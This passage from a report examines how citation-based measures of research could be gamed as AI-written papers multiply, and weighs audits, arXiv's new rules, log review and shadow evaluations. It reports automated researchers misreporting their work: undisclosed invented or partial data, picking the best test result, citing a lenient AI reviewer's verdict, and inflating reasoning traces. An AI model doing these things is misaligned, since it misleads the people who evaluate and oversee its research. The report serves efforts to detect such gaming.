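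The extra votes also add less information than one would expect from their number. If the errors of any two human citers have a correlation of 0.02 and those of any two AI citers 0.1, the formula for effective judgements gives about 48 independent opinions for 1,000 human papers that all assessed the same work, and about 10 for 3,000 AI-written papers. The AI-written papers would then account for 75% of the votes but only about 17% of the independent opinions. The correlations, like the numbers of papers, are invented, and the correlation between AI citers could be much lower if the agents ran on many different models.

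Some safety research is about the models that might write these papers. In the example, those models would supply three-quarters of the citations used to judge which research about them is influential. That gives a developer, or conceivably a model with aims of its own, a reason to care which papers get cited. Even without such a motive, misleading counts would harm conceptual and interpretability research more than most, because it often has no test results to check the counts against.

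The growth in volume would also distort how organisations in the field describe their success. A training programme whose papers receive 2% of all in-field citations would collect 240 a year from the human papers alone. Once the AI-written papers cite in the same proportions, the programme would collect 960. A funder that took citations as evidence of impact would conclude that the programme's influence had quadrupled, even though its research had not changed.

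No real field is known to have reached the point where AI-generated papers make most of the citations, so this outcome is an inference. AI-generated papers have, however, outnumbered human ones at one small conference that invited them. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that handled submissions for the first International Conference on AI Scientists in 2025. Of the 114 submissions, 82 (72%) were AI-generated. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and then a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of the AI-generated papers and 16 of the 32 human ones, which reduced the AI share to 62%. If all the accepted papers had reference lists of equal length, the AI-generated ones would still make most of the citations. The experts would have had to reject about four in five AI-generated papers to accept equal numbers of each kind.

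### Fields that automate at different speeds

Even honest, independent citations become hard to compare when the number of papers suddenly grows. In a hypothetical field, every paper cites 12 papers from the year before. The field publishes 1,000 papers in each of the first two years, then automation raises this to 4,000 a year.

| Year of publication | Papers | Citations received the following year | Average per paper |
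|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 48,000 | 48 |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 48,000 | 12 |

Papers from year 2 have four times the average citations of papers from year 1 or year 3 because they were the last small group published before a large number of new citers arrived. Judging by these averages, a reader would wrongly conclude that research became four times better in year 2 and collapsed as soon as automated researchers arrived. Human authors from year 2 would also look four times as good as automated researchers from year 3, so this distortion can hurt AI systems as well as help them.

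Comparisons between fields fail for the same reason. If a neighbouring field did not automate, its papers from year 2 would average 12 citations, and an excellent paper with 40 would fall below the automated field's average. A university that used citations to divide money between departments would reward whichever subject was easiest to automate.

Fields are likely to differ a good deal in this respect. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents wrote paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, but in a sixth, which needed a laboratory, they could only propose experiments. The two researchers expect agents to move far ahead of people in some fields, probably starting with mathematics. The difference in what agents can do has been observed, but the effect on citation comparisons is inferred from the arithmetic. The effect would be less neat in real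 fields, since authors also cite papers older than a year and may not keep their reference lists the same length.

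## What could make an uptake score harder to game, or replace it?

An evaluator who distrusts citation counts can change which citations she counts or check the research directly. Changing the count usually means that gaming takes more effort, but doesn't prevent it. Direct checks are harder to game, but they take more work per paper, and some research questions can't be checked directly.

### Counting fewer citations

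An uptake score could count only citations from a curated index. Among the authors Ibrahim and colleagues compared, this would remove nearly all of the suspicious authors' citations, but also 43% of the ordinary authors'. Honest authors would probably lose more in AI safety, which relies heavily on preprints. The remaining citations would also arrive later, because journals and conferences take months to review the citing papers. A cheat could still pay one of the mills that seem able to place references in indexed journals.

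The evaluator can also give more weight to citations from authors she trusts. She needs some such starting point, because a score based only on the pattern of citations is open to Sybil identities. A crude version for AI-written research would count each citation from an AI-written paper as a fraction w of a citation from a human one. In the example from the previous section, 50 human papers and 30 AI-written ones cited paper A, while 10 human papers and 90 AI-written ones cited paper B. Their scores become

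paper A = 50 + 30w

paper B = 10 + 90w

Paper A leads 53 to 19 when w is 0.1, but paper B moves ahead once w exceeds two-thirds. Nobody has good evidence for what w should be, so the evaluator's choice would determine the ranking. The method also relies on authors to admit that an AI system wrote a paper, because a paper that someone posts under her own name gets full weight.

### Counting use instead of mentions

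A stricter score would count a citation only if the later work ran the cited code or depended on the cited result. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose a format that would make this easier. Researchers would publish a package containing their claims, code, raw results and failed experiments. In its reference list, they would state how the new work depends on each earlier one, for instance by importing a definition or using a result as the baseline to beat. The format is meant to help AI agents reuse research, but an evaluator could count these dependencies and ignore background citations.

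Many real uses would fail a strict test because papers leave out so much. Liu and colleagues found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them. With the new format, agents' reproduction success rose from 57.4% to 64.4%, but many failures remained.

An automated researcher could game this score by importing its own earlier code into every new project, whether or not the code did anything. To catch this, the evaluator would have to remove the imported code, rerun the experiment and check whether the result changed, which could take as many resources as the original experiment. Conceptual papers have no code to run, so no program can test whether one paper's conclusion would still hold without an argument it takes from another.

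### Keeping the measure secret or changing it

Laboratories can't easily game a measure if they don't know which one will be used. Suppose first place in a ranking is worth $3,000 to a laboratory, and pushing any one measure high enough to win costs $1,000. A laboratory that knows the measure gains $2,000 by gaming it. If the evaluator instead picks one of five measures at random after the papers are submitted, gaming one measure costs $1,000 for an expected return of $600, and gaming all five costs $5,000 to win $3,000. This works only if the measures have different weaknesses. A flood of papers that cite one another raises total citations, the h-index and PageRank together, so choosing randomly among those three would give little protection.

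Secrecy also has drawbacks. Honest researchers can't see what the evaluator values or challenge her mistakes, and people tend to work out the secret from her decisions. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for detecting AI-generated papers don't stay useful for long, partly because users react to them.

Keeping the scoring method secret won't prevent gaming if the score is used to train a system, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. The evaluator could instead train the system with one measure and judge it afterwards by another, provided the two don't share the same flaws.

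### Auditing a random sample

Whatever score she uses, the evaluator can also pick some papers at random and examine them in depth. Suppose that a laboratory submits 10,000 papers, about what ten systems working at the speed of FARS would write in three months, and that 5% have a serious fault such as invented data. If an audit finds an existing fault 80% of the time, the chance that n audits find at least one is

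1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)ⁿ

For 60 papers, this is 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or 91%. Other cases work out as follows:

| Papers audited | 1% faulty | 5% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 71% | over 99% |
| 60 | 38% | 91% | over 99% |
| 100 | 55% | 98% | over 99% |

The laboratory's total output hardly matters, so 60 audits would work just as well on a million papers. If each audit takes an expert two days, the sample takes 120 working days. But finding no faults is weak evidence when faults are rare. If 1% of papers are faulty, 60 audits will turn up no faults 62% of the time.

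The penalty also has to cover more than the sampled papers. Any one faulty paper has only about a 0.5% chance of being discovered (60 ÷ 10,000 × 0.8), so losing credit for that paper alone would be a weak deterrent. The evaluator could instead reduce the laboratory's whole score according to the estimated share of faulty papers, which would also avoid punishing an honest laboratory too harshly for one mistake.

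A laboratory could limit the damage by spreading its 10,000 papers over 100 invented names. An evaluator who audited sixty papers would find two or three faulty ones on average, which would discredit only two or three names. She therefore has to know who controls each system. She also has to draw the sample after the papers are submitted, or the laboratory will fix the ones it expects her to read.

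An evaluator can estimate how many of a paper's citations reflect real use by checking a random sample. If she checks 50 of 400 citations and finds that 20 reflect real use, she can estimate that about 160 of the 400 do, give or take about 50.

### arXiv's new rules

Platforms can make manufactured papers harder to post in the first place. arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year, as Gault (2026) describes:

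| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer-science surveys and position papers must pass peer review first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three active submissions |

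arXiv announced the survey rule in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors must supply proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder. This should reduce the number of machine-written surveys on arXiv, but authors can post them elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. Google Scholar may still count the citations in them. The rule also delays honest work. A conceptual paper about AI safety may well qualify as a position paper, and would then have to wait for a journal or conference.

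Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced the one-year ban on 14 May 2026. According to his statement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, the ban applies when there is incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check a language model's output, such as fabricated references or leftover comments from the model. After the year, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Sigurðsson gives a little milder account in CERN Courier, saying that this condition applies in a number of cases and typically ends after three such papers.

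arXiv can ban an author for one offence, but a moderator has to flag it and a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. Otherwise, a cheat could get a rival banned by adding the rival's name to a bad paper.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, says arXiv banned a number of authors in May. Nobody appears to have measured whether fabricated references have since become rarer on arXiv. The ban does little about citation rings, because their papers cite works that exist. A cheat can also use software to look up every reference before submitting.

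The monthly cap is aimed at volume, and *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out. One person would need 25 months to post a ring of 50 papers, while 25 people could do it in one month. The main obstacle for a cheat is then finding 25 people with accounts in good standing, and AI has probably not made them much easier to find.

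The cap did not reduce submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4% more than in September, but the daily average rose by only about 1% because October has an extra day. Monthly submissions had been around 30,000 between March and July, so growth slowed sharply after the cap began, though one month is too short to show that the cap was the reason. 澎湃新闻 reports that nearly 4,000 papers were waiting for release, and Sigurðsson concedes that the limit has delayed good papers too.

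Google Scholar and ResearchGate have done less in public. Google has mostly removed fake citations only after they were publicized, and ResearchGate did not remove a paper even though it was labelled as an experiment.

### Reading the logs and code

The most obvious alternative to counting citations is to check how a result was produced. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much this helps by giving two automated researchers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a puzzle that neither could have seen before. In the puzzle, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

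In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In such runs, the system had often used only part of the data or invented its own, and it sometimes didn't mention this in the finished paper.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. The researchers took five versions of a project and swapped their test scores so that the version with the worst development results had the best final test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that version in 49% of 200 trials, and never chose it before the swap. A reader of the paper would see that version's impressive score but not that there had been four other attempts.

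Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of fault. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on the test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
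| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 78.3% of faulty projects, close to the 80% assumed in the audit example. It also flagged 30.0% of sound ones. These figures may be too favourable, because the auditor had instructions for each type of fault and the researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, but newer models might do better.

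As with the citation detectors, false alarms would outnumber real cases if faults were uncommon. If 100 of every 1,000 papers were faulty, the auditor would flag 78 of them, along with 270 sound papers. Fewer than one in four flagged papers would have the fault. The auditor could still help decide which papers an expert should examine first.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers. Storing them is cheap, but a dishonest developer could delete failed runs from the logs. Luo and colleagues altered some logs themselves when they planted faults. An evaluator can prevent such tampering by running the system on her own computers and keeping the records there. If she scores the records for completeness, though, that score can also be gamed. For example, an agent could record many reasoning steps that satisfy the format but contain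 no real reasoning, which Dogah calls trace inflation.

### Letting the original authors judge

A paper can pass such checks and still contribute nothing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can produce research worth publishing, using what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months thinking about the problem.

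The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a tabular model don't match the model's assumptions. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in credits for using the model and further credits for experiments.

The authors gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost entirely without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small tests. In the second project, the agent tried a few warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

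The agents could also consult AI reviewers. A reviewer set up by the team never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the human experts' objections. An outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Each evaluation takes days of expert time, so Kirgis and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for other methods.

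A developer could game shadow evaluations by reporting only the questions on which its system did well. Kirgis and colleagues point out that peer review has the same weakness, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. If each weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. An independent body could prevent selective reporting in shadow evaluations by choosing the questions and publishing every result. However, shadow evaluations can compare systems only on questions that human teams have just finished, so they can't be used to judge an answer to a question that no human team has studied.

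### Testing a fix or checking a proof

Some research can be scored by its effect. An August 2026 study by Anthropic scored automated researchers by whether they had mitigated target failures. For example, a model might flatter users in 30% of test conversations. If an automated researcher finds a training method that reduces this to 5%, the evaluator has evidence that the method works, whether or not anyone cites it.

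The automated researcher may, however, have trained the model to behave well only in conversations like those in the test. The evaluator needs other conversations that the researcher has never seen, and she should check that the model hasn't become worse in other ways. Building such tests takes work, and somebody has to know about the failure beforehand.

Mathematics has a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

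Anyone can easily rerun a Lean proof, but the computer checks only the theorem as written in Lean. If that theorem differs from the paper's claim, the proof may be valid and the claim false, so a person still has to compare the two. RMF24's Polish report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* adds that people have to trust the tools and whoever operates them.

Researchers could also easily inflate a count of verified proofs with trivial theorems. Even an important result may be of limited use if nobody can follow it. In the same report, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complains that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining its results to people, and Terence Tao warns that publishing discoveries in bulk without context could harm the field.

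### The case for keeping metrics

Defenders of metrics can reply that expert checks do not scale. At two days a paper, checking everything FARS produced in its 228-hour run would take 200 days of expert work. About 21 experts would have to work without a day off to keep up with that one system. arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 papers a day, but their checks are much shallower than an audit.

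Better AI may not help checking keep up with the production of papers. Ma argues that better writing models let one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to work through each paper separately. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv is testing moderation by language models but is far from using it, according to 澎湃新闻.

This is a strong objection to checking every paper, but an evaluator who only wants to compare laboratories can audit a random sample of 60 papers from each. If she wants to find the best paper among 10,000, a random sample won't help, and she probably needs a quick score for the first sort. She could then have experts read the 50 highest-scoring papers, which would take 100 working days. A gamed paper might still make the shortlist, but the experts would be much less likely to choose it as the best. Good papers with low scores would never reach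 them, so she should add a few papers chosen at random from the rest to see what the score is missing.

### Safety research without a direct check

The defenders' other objection is that proofs and tests exist only for some questions. In AI safety, the available checks often cover only part of what researchers want to know:

| Research | Possible direct check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
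| Correcting a known failure in a current model | Test the model in new situations | Whether the method works on later models |
| Explaining a model's internal workings | Plant a known feature and see whether the method finds it | Whether explanations of other features are right |
| Detecting deception | Train a model to hide something and test the detector | Whether it would catch deception that nobody planted |
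| Proofs about idealised agents | Verify the proof by computer | Whether real systems resemble the idealised ones |
| Arguments about how future systems will behave | None until such systems exist | Nearly everything |

The last row includes much conceptual safety research. If a conceptual argument correctly predicts a danger, waiting for the evidence could be harmful. Proposals for governing AI have a similar problem, because governments can rarely test a policy for an emergency that hasn't happened. Shadow evaluations could cover some of this work, but only where human researchers have already studied the same question, and their judgement could be wrong too.

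To make arguments easier to inspect, Ma suggests that authors publish each paper with a blueprint, a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that shows which of them support or contradict one another. Reviewers could then examine one link at a time and divide the work between them. The idea is still only a prototype, and breaking an argument into parts takes expert judgement. A language model could also produce a blueprint for a bad argument in which every link is plausible but a crucial assumption is left out. A reviewer who checked only the links in the diagram would miss the omission.
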